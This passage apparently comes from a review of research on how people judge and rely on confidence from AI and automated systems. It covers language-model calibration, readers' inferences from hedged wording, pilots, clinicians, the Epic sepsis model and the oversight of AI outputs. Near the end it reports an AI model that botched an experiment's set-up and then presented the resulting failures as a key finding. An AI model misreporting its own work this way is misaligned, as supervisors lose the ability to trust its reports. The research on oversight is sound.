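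Zonca and colleagues' second experiment does well by this standard. Participants knew what counted as a right answer, earned more for being right, saw the outcomes and were given the advisers' records as numbers. Wrong beliefs about the advisers can therefore explain little of the remaining shortfall. It is impossible to tell how much of the rest comes from bad updating or from bad choices, because participants gave only a final direction and not the probabilities behind it.

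The benchmark had some advantages over any person. Zonca and colleagues trained it on 7,680 simulated judges generated with the same algorithms as the advisers, so the model contained detailed information about how errors and confidence are related in this task. It also retained all the information from hundreds of trials, and Zonca and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the mental effort of the calculation. That effort may not have been worth it for participants, because final answers earned up to €5 on a scale from 20% to 80% right, which made five percentage points of accuracy worth about 40 cents.

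Another objection is that discounting advice may be sensible outside the laboratory. *Context of advice* argues that real advisers can have selfish motives, put in less effort or be misunderstood, so favoring one's own view is a reasonable default. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a later chapter of the same thesis, accepts that people would earn more in such experiments by taking more advice, but points out that too much trust is dangerous outside them. This is a good defence of an average influence below 0.5, but not of giving more influence to advisers who are more confident without being more accurate, since a wary person should be especially careful with them.

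The influence measure also misses some effects of advice. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* notes that when a good adviser largely agrees with someone, the person's answer hardly changes but their confidence may. Zonca and colleagues did not ask for confidence in the final answer, and their influence measure excluded trials where the two answers were less than 5° apart. Their results therefore concern how people correct their answers, and cannot distinguish a participant who believed a confident adviser's answer from one who adopted it while privately doubting it.

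*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a second benchmark that would help separate the two causes. The benchmark is how well a rational person could do while following the adviser as often overall as the participant did. If the participant does worse than this, the difference must come from following the advice on the wrong occasions. The rest of the participant's loss comes from following it too rarely or too often. Zonca and colleagues did not make this comparison. A steady weight of 0.36 would cause only a small loss, which suggests that much of the loss came from failing to adjust the weight to each trial, at least for participants who averaged.

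No Bayesian model is needed to show that people decided poorly with the more accurate adviser. In the first experiment, participants would have been right six percentage points more often if they had copied every answer from this adviser. In the second, participants saw on screen that the adviser was about 20 points more accurate than they were, yet copying it would still have raised their accuracy by four points.

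## Reading a language model's confidence from its words

The advisers in Zonca and colleagues' experiments attached a percentage to every answer. Chatbots usually answer in prose, so readers have to use phrases such as "I think", or the tone and length of an explanation, to judge how much confidence an answer conveys. They have to do this before they can ask whether the confidence is justified.

### Internal, stated and inferred confidence

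A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Researchers measure its internal confidence in the answers to a multiple-choice question by the probabilities it assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" after the question. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. Because this is also generated text, it may not match the internal probabilities. Inferred confidence is what a reader concludes from the wording. In some experiments, readers rate how sure the model seems, and in others they rate how likely the answer is to be right. These ratings can differ because a reader can think that a model is sure but wrong.

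For any group of answers, the reader's total error is the sum of three differences:

$$\text{inferred}-\text{accuracy}=(\text{inferred}-\text{stated})+(\text{stated}-\text{internal})+(\text{internal}-\text{accuracy}).$$

Suppose a model's answers on some topic are right 55% of the time. Its internal confidence averages 60%, it reports 90% when asked, and readers take its prose to mean 95%. The readers' confidence is then 40 points too high, and 30 of those points come from the gap between the model's internal and stated confidence. A reader who learns which answers were right can measure the 40-point error but can't tell from the outcomes what caused it.

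*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders often cannot access the internal probabilities of commercial models. Most tests of recent models therefore measure stated confidence.

### How well calibrated recent models are

Language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident in their preferred answers, and 79% of those answers were right. They were overconfident when judging whether a supplied answer was true and on logic problems from the American law-school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right. On science questions and reading comprehension, which were much easier for them, all but the smallest model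 were underconfident.

One of the sets, LifeEval, varies the difficulty of a single task. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and gives a probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the correct probability. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

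Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect when they see it in people. It can arise without any tendency towards optimism, because confidence that follows difficulty only loosely will fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones. The confidence of models that reason at length before answering followed difficulty more closely, and these models' expected calibration error on LifeEval averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

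ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them newer, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The test had 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. The weakest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and about the exact wording of well-known books. Some questions were impossible to answer without local knowledge, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. On these, the better models reported 25%, the chance of a lucky guess, although they guessed right considerably more often than that.

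The paper ranks models by Brier score, which depends on accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration. Five of the 15 models did worse than the paper's baseline for random guessing, 0.1875, but a calibrated model that always reported 50% would also do worse than that baseline.

Murphy's split of the Brier score gives a better comparison. Subtracting the score from $\bar a(1-\bar a)$, where $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy, leaves the discrimination term minus the calibration term. This difference measures how much the stated confidence adds to knowing the overall accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of the questions and scored 0.103, so its confidence added 0.04. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right on 70.5% and scored 0.105, so the volunteer's confidence added 0.10. The volunteer was clearly better at knowing which answers to doubt, despite the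 nearly equal scores, but one volunteer is weak evidence about people in general.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors on reasoning with proofs of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and above 0.4 for several older models. At the highest level of confidence, where users are most likely to accept an answer without checking it, the error was under 0.01 for GPT-5.2 but 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

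Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, has more recent figures. When the test first appeared, models were right on less than 10% of the questions, with calibration errors above 80 points. In late 2026 the most accurate model on the leaderboard was right on 54.8%, with an error of 39 points. The next two were right on 46.5% and 46.4% but had errors of 20 and 51 points, so models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. The leaderboard squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so its errors are at least as large as the expected calibration error.

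The exam's question selection makes models look more overconfident than they are. The organizers considered only questions that several leading models had already answered incorrectly. If a calibrated model gives a thousand answers with 90% confidence and a test keeps only the hundred wrong ones, the model will score 0% on that test despite its 90% confidence. Later models weren't used to select the questions, but their results are distorted in the same way insofar as they repeat earlier models' mistakes.

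A model's calibration on one kind of task is a poor guide to its calibration on another, and its estimates of its own performance may not reflect the difference. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a sketch-guessing game in which an earlier Gemini model predicted that it would get about 10 of 20 sketches right. It got fewer than one right on average, but afterwards estimated that it had got about 14.

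### What readers infer from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared models' internal confidence with readers' judgments. The models are old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from a broad academic test, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its internal confidence.

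The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with one model's answers and explanations, but not its internal confidence, and gave the probability that each answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues define the calibration gap as the difference between readers' and models' calibration, and the discrimination gap as the difference in how well readers and models tell right answers from wrong ones. The table uses the same measure of discrimination as before, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

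| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, readers of default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination, readers of default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
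| Discrimination, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, the calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and only 0.02 for GPT-4o. The discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three. Readers were mostly overconfident about the multiple-choice answers and only slightly better than chance at telling which were right.

Part of the calibration gap may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions so that low and high internal confidence both appeared often, which made the sample harder than usual. GPT-4o answered 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who correctly believed that the model was right on 85% of trivia would have looked overconfident by 22 points. The selection did not hurt the model's own calibration, because choosing questions by internal confidence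 does not change the share of right answers at each confidence level. Accuracy fell less for GPT-3.5, from 63% to 55%, and only from 51% to 50% for PaLM 2, so the selection cannot explain PaLM 2's gap.

The prompts for the default explanations also gave the models little opportunity to express doubt. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers told each model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that a model tends to produce text supporting an answer it has already given, and they suggest that training on human preferences rewards long, convincing explanations. The gap might be smaller if models could express doubt while still working on the question.

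### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write explanations that were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three lengths. The long GPT-3.5 explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones 34, and the shortest stated only the answer and the degree of certainty. Readers were more confident when the explanation expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements).

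Because a language model can write a long explanation of any answer, relying on length makes less sense than it may with human writers, who can usually say more about a subject they know. A model can also produce doubts on request. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to explain why it was unsure of a correct physics answer, it raised an irrelevant concern about direction.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence $p$. The rule was

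$$\text{wording}=\begin{cases}\text{"not sure"} & p\le\theta_1\\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{"sure"} & p>\theta_2.\end{cases}$$

They tested this rule on existing judgments rather than in a new experiment, keeping only those in which the reader had happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen. In this subset, the calibration gap shrank by 71% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2, and with GPT-4o, readers were slightly better calibrated than the model. The discrimination gap shrank by 65% for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o.

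These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, calibration error averaged 0.203 and discrimination averaged 0.649 across all the cut-offs they tried, which would close a little under 40% of each gap. But many of those cut-offs would be poor choices in practice. The method could also understate the benefit, since whether participants saw "sure" or "not sure" was unrelated to accuracy. Regular users of a model with matched wording might learn to rely on that wording more.

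Wording matched to the models' confidence did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions. They chose the models' answer on 82% of the questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the models were right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can look it up, ask someone else or leave the question open.

### "I'm not sure, but"

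*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. One group worked without AI, and the others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's search chatbot of the time, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

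| Group | Agreed with AI | Confidence in AI's answers (1 to 5) | Intention to use AI (1 to 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 | 72.8% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 3.36 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | – | 74.2% |

All the differences between the first two rows are statistically significant, but those between the first and third are not. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, but hardly changed their ratings of its competence and honesty. People in the group that saw these hedges also searched the internet for 34.1% of the answers that had one and 23.0% of those that didn't.

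The improvement in accuracy depends on how bad the AI was. When it was right, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. When it was wrong, a hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. If the AI is right on a share $a$ of the questions, the net effect of a hedge in percentage points is

$$-3.0\,a+8.4\,(1-a),$$

which is positive only if $a$ is below about 74%. For the general hedges, the break-even point is about 57%. These estimates are rough, but random hedges would probably lower people's accuracy with an AI that is right on 90% of questions. What such an AI needs is hedges on the answers that are more likely to be wrong, which this experiment did not test.

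### What an AI label changes

People's beliefs about AI also affect how they judge its confidence. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) tested this in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. In most of their seven experiments, participants watched what appeared to be another person and a machine make choices, and rated how confident each seemed from 0 to 100. The researchers generated or replayed the choices, matching the two for accuracy and response times.

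| Task | Participants | Confidence seen in the person | Confidence seen in the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a faint pattern, human-like timing | 113 | 45.7 | 54.2 |
| Finding a faint pattern, machine-like timing | 109 | 52.1 | 64.2 |
| Same, with "computer algorithm" instead of "robot" | 56 | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Comparing the populations of two countries | 59 | 59.1 | 63.2 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 60 | 70.3 | 69.9 |

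The label raised perceived confidence by 4 to 12 points in the first four tasks and made no overall difference for emotions. In a further experiment, 52 people could revise their own choices after seeing advice. When the advice contradicted them, the odds that they changed their minds were about four times as high if it came from an algorithm.

Colombatto and Fleming call this an illusion of confidence, and trace it to beliefs about what machines do well. To test the cause, they showed 57 people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. When both then performed equally well, without feedback, participants still saw 3.8 points more confidence in the one with the better record. This shows that beliefs about accuracy affect perceived confidence, but participants were hardly wrong to rely on the record, because a 25-point difference over 44 choices each is useful evidence and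 nobody told them it no longer applied. The extra confidence people attributed to a "robot" is harder to defend if they never had good evidence that robots excel at the task. But in the first experiment, this effect was strongest at the start and weakened as people watched.

These experiments involved choices and response times. When people read identical text instead, an AI label can have the opposite effect on belief. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports this reduction from a survey experiment with 3,861 people. The Debrief describes another experiment, in which 433 people rated health posts written by GPT-4. Labeling the posts as AI-generated lowered the credibility of accurate ones and often raised that of false ones. This is worse than general distrust because it makes true and false posts harder to tell apart.

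The two sets of results may be compatible, because readers could think that an AI is more certain than a person and also less likely to be right about health or the news. To find out, researchers would have to ask readers about both certainty and accuracy for the same text.

### Whether numbers would make checking easier

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, people can check it by grouping answers with the same percentage and counting how many are right. When the model uses words, the conclusion also depends on how the reader interprets them. Suppose a model is right on 78% of the answers it calls "fairly likely". A reader who takes the phrase to mean 70% will conclude that the model is underconfident, and one who takes it to mean 85% will conclude that it is overconfident, even though both counted correctly.

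Readers interpret a model's wording differently. In Steyvers and colleagues' second set of experiments, the average correlation between two participants' ratings of the nine explanation styles was about 0.55 for multiple-choice answers and 0.34 for trivia. Kim and colleagues asked people why the AI hedged. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 thought it could not answer the question, but a few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human. Someone who thinks a model hedges to avoid liability has no reason to treat its hedges as probabilities.

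A number removes this ambiguity, but the experiments described earlier do not suggest that people will notice miscalibration without help. When they weren't shown outcomes, most participants in the city-photo experiment missed the miscalibration even though they saw percentages, and those in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment tended to follow high confidence even when the answer was wrong. Numbers were much more useful with immediate feedback, as in Li and Steyvers' dot-display experiment, though Zonca and colleagues' participants had both numbers and immediate feedback and still corrected too little.

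Numerical confidence ratings also help less if a model uses only a few different values, as GPT-5.2 did in the test described earlier, because a user then has little basis for choosing which answers to recheck.

Words could work nearly as well as numbers if a model always used the same phrase for the same range of probabilities and gave readers that range. Some models may be able to do this for simple likelihoods. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) scored how well models put likelihoods into words, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.96, but no model scored above 0.40 on tasks that required them to convey uncertainty.

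Numerical confidence is therefore useful mainly because people can record it and check it against outcomes. For a user who never learns the outcomes, numbers make the model's confidence clearer but give no more reason to believe it. None of these user experiments gave one group numbers and another group words for the same answers and then showed both groups the outcomes, so they don't measure how much faster people would detect miscalibration with numbers.

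## Pilots and hospital staff as users of automated confidence

Most participants in the experiments described so far were online volunteers or students, who used a predictor briefly and had little to lose. Pilots and hospital staff have years of training, and their mistakes can kill people. They may therefore check a predictor more carefully, or may be too busy to check it at all.

### Pilots with an icing aid

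In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. Ice sometimes built up on the aircraft, and a neural-network aid helped the pilots detect it and choose a response. Half of the pilots knew only that the aid was 70% reliable overall. The others also saw its confidence in its current advice and how that confidence had changed over recent cases.

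Pilots who saw the automated system's confidence as it changed had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) reports that pilots who didn't see the changing confidence made twice as many errors and were more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when the workload was high.

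Such a display can help a pilot make more correct decisions. Suppose an aid chooses between two diagnoses and gives 60 of 100 answers with 90% confidence, 20 with 50% and 20 with 30%. If it is calibrated, it is right 70 times. A pilot who knows only that the aid is right 70% of the time does best to always follow it. A pilot who sees its confidence in each answer can choose the other diagnosis whenever that confidence is 30%, and will be right 78 times.

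The pilots benefited from the aid's discrimination, but the experiment did not test whether they could detect miscalibration, because McGuirl and Sarter defined the displayed confidence as an accurate prediction of the aid's own accuracy. Pilots who saw the displayed confidence estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely than pilots who didn't. This is a little surprising, since the researchers had told the second group the aid's overall accuracy, and it suggests that people don't simply adopt a reliability figure they have read.

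Each session also included one equipment failure that the pilots were supposed to notice on a panel, but nobody in either group noticed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display did not add to the pilots' workload. Price objects that when every pilot misses the failure, the comparison cannot show whether one display demands more attention than the other.

### Students with similar displays

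All of McGuirl and Sarter's participants were pilots, so the experiment cannot show whether their training mattered. The nearest comparisons come from students doing other tasks.

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss had 41 students look for a military target in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. After each image, an automated aid displayed its confidence that a target was present, and the students learned after each answer whether they were right. The aid was calibrated, so a target was present in, for example, 75% of the images for which it displayed 75% confidence. As the aid's confidence rose, students reported more targets and made more false alarms. Spain and Bliss describe the false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence and compare them to automation bias, in which people use automated advice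 as a shortcut instead of doing their own analysis.

The figures suggest that the students relied on the aid too little. With poor images, they reported a target about 80% of the time when the aid gave 75% confidence in one, and about 40% of the time when it gave 25%. Given the false-alarm rates, they were right on roughly 64% of the images at 75% confidence and 53% of those at 25%. Someone who ignored the images and always answered "target" at 75% and "no target" at 25% would have been right 75% of the time in both cases. Following good advice that a target is likely normally produces more false alarms.

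Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, studied a task closer to flying. They analyzed the answers of 324 students, who looked at radar images of severe storms and judged whether a planned route would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. One group saw only the radar images, while three others also saw a probability for each route, from tools of different quality. Participants gave their confidence in each decision, and the Brier scores below measure how close that confidence was to the actual outcomes (lower is better).

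| Tool | Tool's Brier score | Participants, training | Participants, test | Participants, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| About as accurate as current forecasts | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Moderately better | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Much better | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

A student who copied the tool's probability would have matched its score. Compared with the group that had no tool, students achieved about a third of the possible improvement with the weakest tool and half with the best. They improved with practice, and those who did well in training with the better tools also tended to do well in the test.

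The tools may not have been calibrated. The researchers generated the probabilities from the known outcomes, aiming only at a given Brier score. They explain that a score of 0.09 means an average forecast of about 70% for routes that met bad weather and 30% for those that did not. If every forecast had been close to those averages, bad weather would have followed every forecast above 50%, and the tool would have been extremely underconfident. A calibrated tool with the same score could give forecasts of 90% and 10% and be wrong a tenth of the time. The examples in the paper vary more than the averages suggest, so the tool was probably somewhere between these two cases. A student who noticed underconfidence could have done better than the tool, but on average the students did much worse.

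Trust ratings barely tracked the quality of the tools. They averaged 4.16 with radar alone, 4.02 with the weakest tool and about 4.6 with each of the other two. Parmar and Thomas suspect that the questionnaire was a poor fit, and consider it better suited to warning systems.

They also acknowledge that students may not behave like pilots. But earlier work they cite gives little reason to expect pilots to do much better, since pilots with a probabilistic storm-avoidance model still underestimated the risk and flew through areas the model had marked. The benefit of a confidence display also seems to depend on the task. Price tested several such displays with people choosing a prescription-drug plan, and none changed trust or performance compared with no display.

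### Noticing failures during other work

McGuirl and Sarter's pilots missed equipment failures, which resembles a well-known result in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In that study, 40 people each completed four half-hour sessions of a simulated flight. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

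After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for people whose automation's reliability kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whatever the reliability. So they could recognize a failure, but had stopped checking often enough when they were busy with other tasks. Massey and Wu's participants, by contrast, misjudged changes that they were watching for.

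These missed failures also distort the operator's evidence about reliability. Suppose a routine catches 80 of 100 malfunctions and the operator knows about every success. An operator who notices 33% of the 20 failures will count about 7 and conclude that the routine is 92% reliable. One who notices 82% will count about 16 and conclude that it is 83% reliable. The first operator could apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still trust the routine too much, and that trust is a reason to check it even less.

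Some reduction in checking is sensible, because people can't use the attention they spend checking a reliable automated routine for steering. A low detection rate shows that they missed failures, but judging whether they were wrong to check less also requires knowing what they gained on their other tasks. Calling their behavior "complacency" assumes that the gain was too small to justify the missed failures.

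*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The review also suggests that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, an American company that sells health-record software, built a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from their health record. The software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes during a hospital stay, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it.

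In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's discrimination was 0.63 (0.5 is chance), while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues also judged its calibration to be poor.

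Staff would have needed to know the outcomes of many patients to see this for themselves. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves, as in Li and Steyvers' analysis, a model with a discrimination of 0.80 that flagged the same number of patients would have missed about 43% of sepsis cases, and about 21% of its alerts would have been right. By the sample-size formula used earlier, distinguishing the observed 12% of correct alerts from 21% takes about 110 alerts with known outcomes. Distinguishing the observed 67% of missed cases from 43% takes only about 26 sepsis patients, but finding that many would take nearly 400 admissions at Michigan's sepsis rate.

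A clinician who sees many patients could reach those numbers within months, but collecting the right evidence is harder. Clinicians see a false alert when it happens, but a missed case produces no alert, so someone has to look up old scores for patients who turned out to have sepsis. A doctor who judged the model only by its alerts would need over four times as many outcomes as one who reviewed sepsis cases, and would learn nothing about the misses.

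Alerts can also seem more useful than they are. Of the 843 sepsis patients whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. For the other 660, the alert matched what staff were already doing. Wong and colleagues used patient records, which don't show what staff thought of the model, so their study can't establish whether clinicians had noticed its poor performance. Clinicians who ignored the alerts may have distrusted them or just been busy.

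Epic disputed the findings, but in 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model. Epic began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. It also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics.

That last change addressed a serious problem, because a model that uses such orders can predict sepsis from the fact that doctors already suspect it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) measured the effect on the original model in about 77,000 stays at Michigan. The model's discrimination was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay and 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It did no better than chance when the study also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to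 act on a suspicion of sepsis. These results are weak evidence about the revised version, which needs its own tests in each hospital because local training makes it a different model in each.

The timing problem could mislead even an attentive clinician. High scores would regularly accompany sepsis, so the model would appear to work. The clinician would have to compare the time of each score with the time of the first treatment to see that the warning had come too late to help.

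### Warnings triggered by behavior

In the city-photo experiments, telling people about an AI's miscalibration beforehand lowered their trust without clearly improving their decisions. Another approach is to prompt people only when they seem to be relying on a system too much. Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested this in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* with online volunteers who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either accepted the drone's automatic inspection or examined the image themselves.

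Okamura and Yamada say that a person over-trusts the automation when

$$P_{\text{trust}}>\hat P_{\text{man}}\quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{man}}>P_{\text{auto}}.$$

The first condition is that the person thinks the automation is more likely to succeed ($P_{\text{trust}}$) than they are ($\hat P_{\text{man}}$). Software cannot measure these beliefs directly, so it treats the choice of automatic inspection as a sign of them. The second condition is that the person's true success rate is higher than the automation's. When both conditions held for the current choice and for at least one of the previous two choices, the participant saw or heard a warning.

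The automation was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the automation's accuracy fell to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed the drop, but participants were not told whether individual inspections had been correct. Those who inspected by hand during the storm were right about 86% of the time.

| Warning | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Accuracy, storm |
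|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a warning, people hardly reacted to the storm or the indicator. Pilots in the icing study made good use of changing confidence, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that training may not explain the contrast. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", worked best. It nearly tripled manual inspections compared with no warning and significantly improved how well people and drone together distinguished roads with potholes from roads without. The differences in plain accuracy were not significant, although the 12-point gain is about what would be expected from the extra manual inspections.

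The groups were small, with 18 to 29 people each, and the analysis left out 78 of the 194 recruits, who had steered the drone off course and run out of time. Manual inspection was also slower than using the automation. By Okamura and Yamada's timings, a participant who inspected every checkpoint by hand would have completed only about 20 of the required 22 in time, so finishing the task required some use of the automation.

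People may also have obeyed the message without changing their opinion of the drone. But the share of people in that group who triggered a warning had fallen from 45% to 7% by the last checkpoint analyzed, so many of them had stopped waiting to be prompted. Okamura and Yamada did not test whether people would return to the automation once the weather improved, as someone who had understood the problem should.

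A greater difficulty is that the warning depends on the software having the correct value of $P_{\text{auto}}$, which the researchers set themselves in the experiment. A system that wrongly estimated its accuracy at 90% during the storm would have issued no warnings, so the method can correct a user's misplaced trust only when the system's estimate of its own accuracy is sound.

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, compared good and poor self-assessment by having participants work with two image classifiers. Both were right 80% of the time and asked for help when they were unsure. One used its raw output probability as its confidence, which was often high for wrong answers. The other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct. Participants reported about 40% more trust in the second classifier, and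 together they and the classifier performed about 5% better. The extra trust was at least partly deserved, because the second classifier's requests for help better indicated when it was wrong. Each of the two rounds had only eight participants, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

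## Which laboratory findings carry over to the oversight of AI outputs

Most of the experiments shared conditions that real oversight often lacks, and the findings differ in which of those conditions they depend on. In Li and Steyvers' dot-display experiment, people judged fifty similar answers from an AI that never changed, and learned after each one whether it was right. An engineer who reviews an AI agent's code may learn of a fault only months later, after the company has replaced the model.

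| Condition in most experiments | Findings that depend on it | Common situation in oversight |
|---|---|---|
| People learn each outcome at once | They learn when to accept a miscalibrated AI's answers | Outcomes are late, costly or missing |
| The predictor does not change | Old outcomes count as much as new ones | Companies replace models often |
| The tasks are similar | One cut-off works for every case | One system does many kinds of work |
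| People see enough outcomes to find the fault | Missing the fault counts as a human error | People check a few outputs |
| The checker has an independent view | Agreement with the checker is evidence of accuracy | The checker has already seen the AI's answers and confidence |
| Nobody adjusts confidence to pass the check | A good record is a guide to later answers | Developers see the results and retrain |

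### Late, costly and missing outcomes

Findings about learning carry over where outcomes come quickly. Someone who runs an AI's code against reliable tests is in nearly the same position as Li and Steyvers' participants. A manager who reads an AI's five-year market forecasts is closer to the people in the city-photo experiment, who saw no outcomes and mostly took the stated confidence at face value. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports another experiment without feedback, in which an AI recommended "Over 21" or "Under 21". Participants as a group did not learn during the session. They tended to stay close to their first opinion, and reacted differently depending on whether the advice confirmed or contradicted it. The AI gave no probabilities, so the result concerns its reliability rather than its calibration.

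Outcomes that arrive months later are still useful if software stores the AI's stated confidence with each answer. A checker can then compare each outcome with the stored confidence instead of relying on memory.

Calibration is harder to check when it takes a lot of work to find out whether an output is correct. The research group Epoch AI tested leading models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this kind of testing takes more effort than most standard benchmarks. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on the length of the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A supervisor who read only the conclusions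 could have accepted them, because the error was in the experiment's set-up.

Automatic scores are a poor substitute for this kind of grading. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded six models by hand, and none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. But if grading one output by hand takes an hour, grading 150 takes nearly four working weeks.

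### Changing systems and varied tasks

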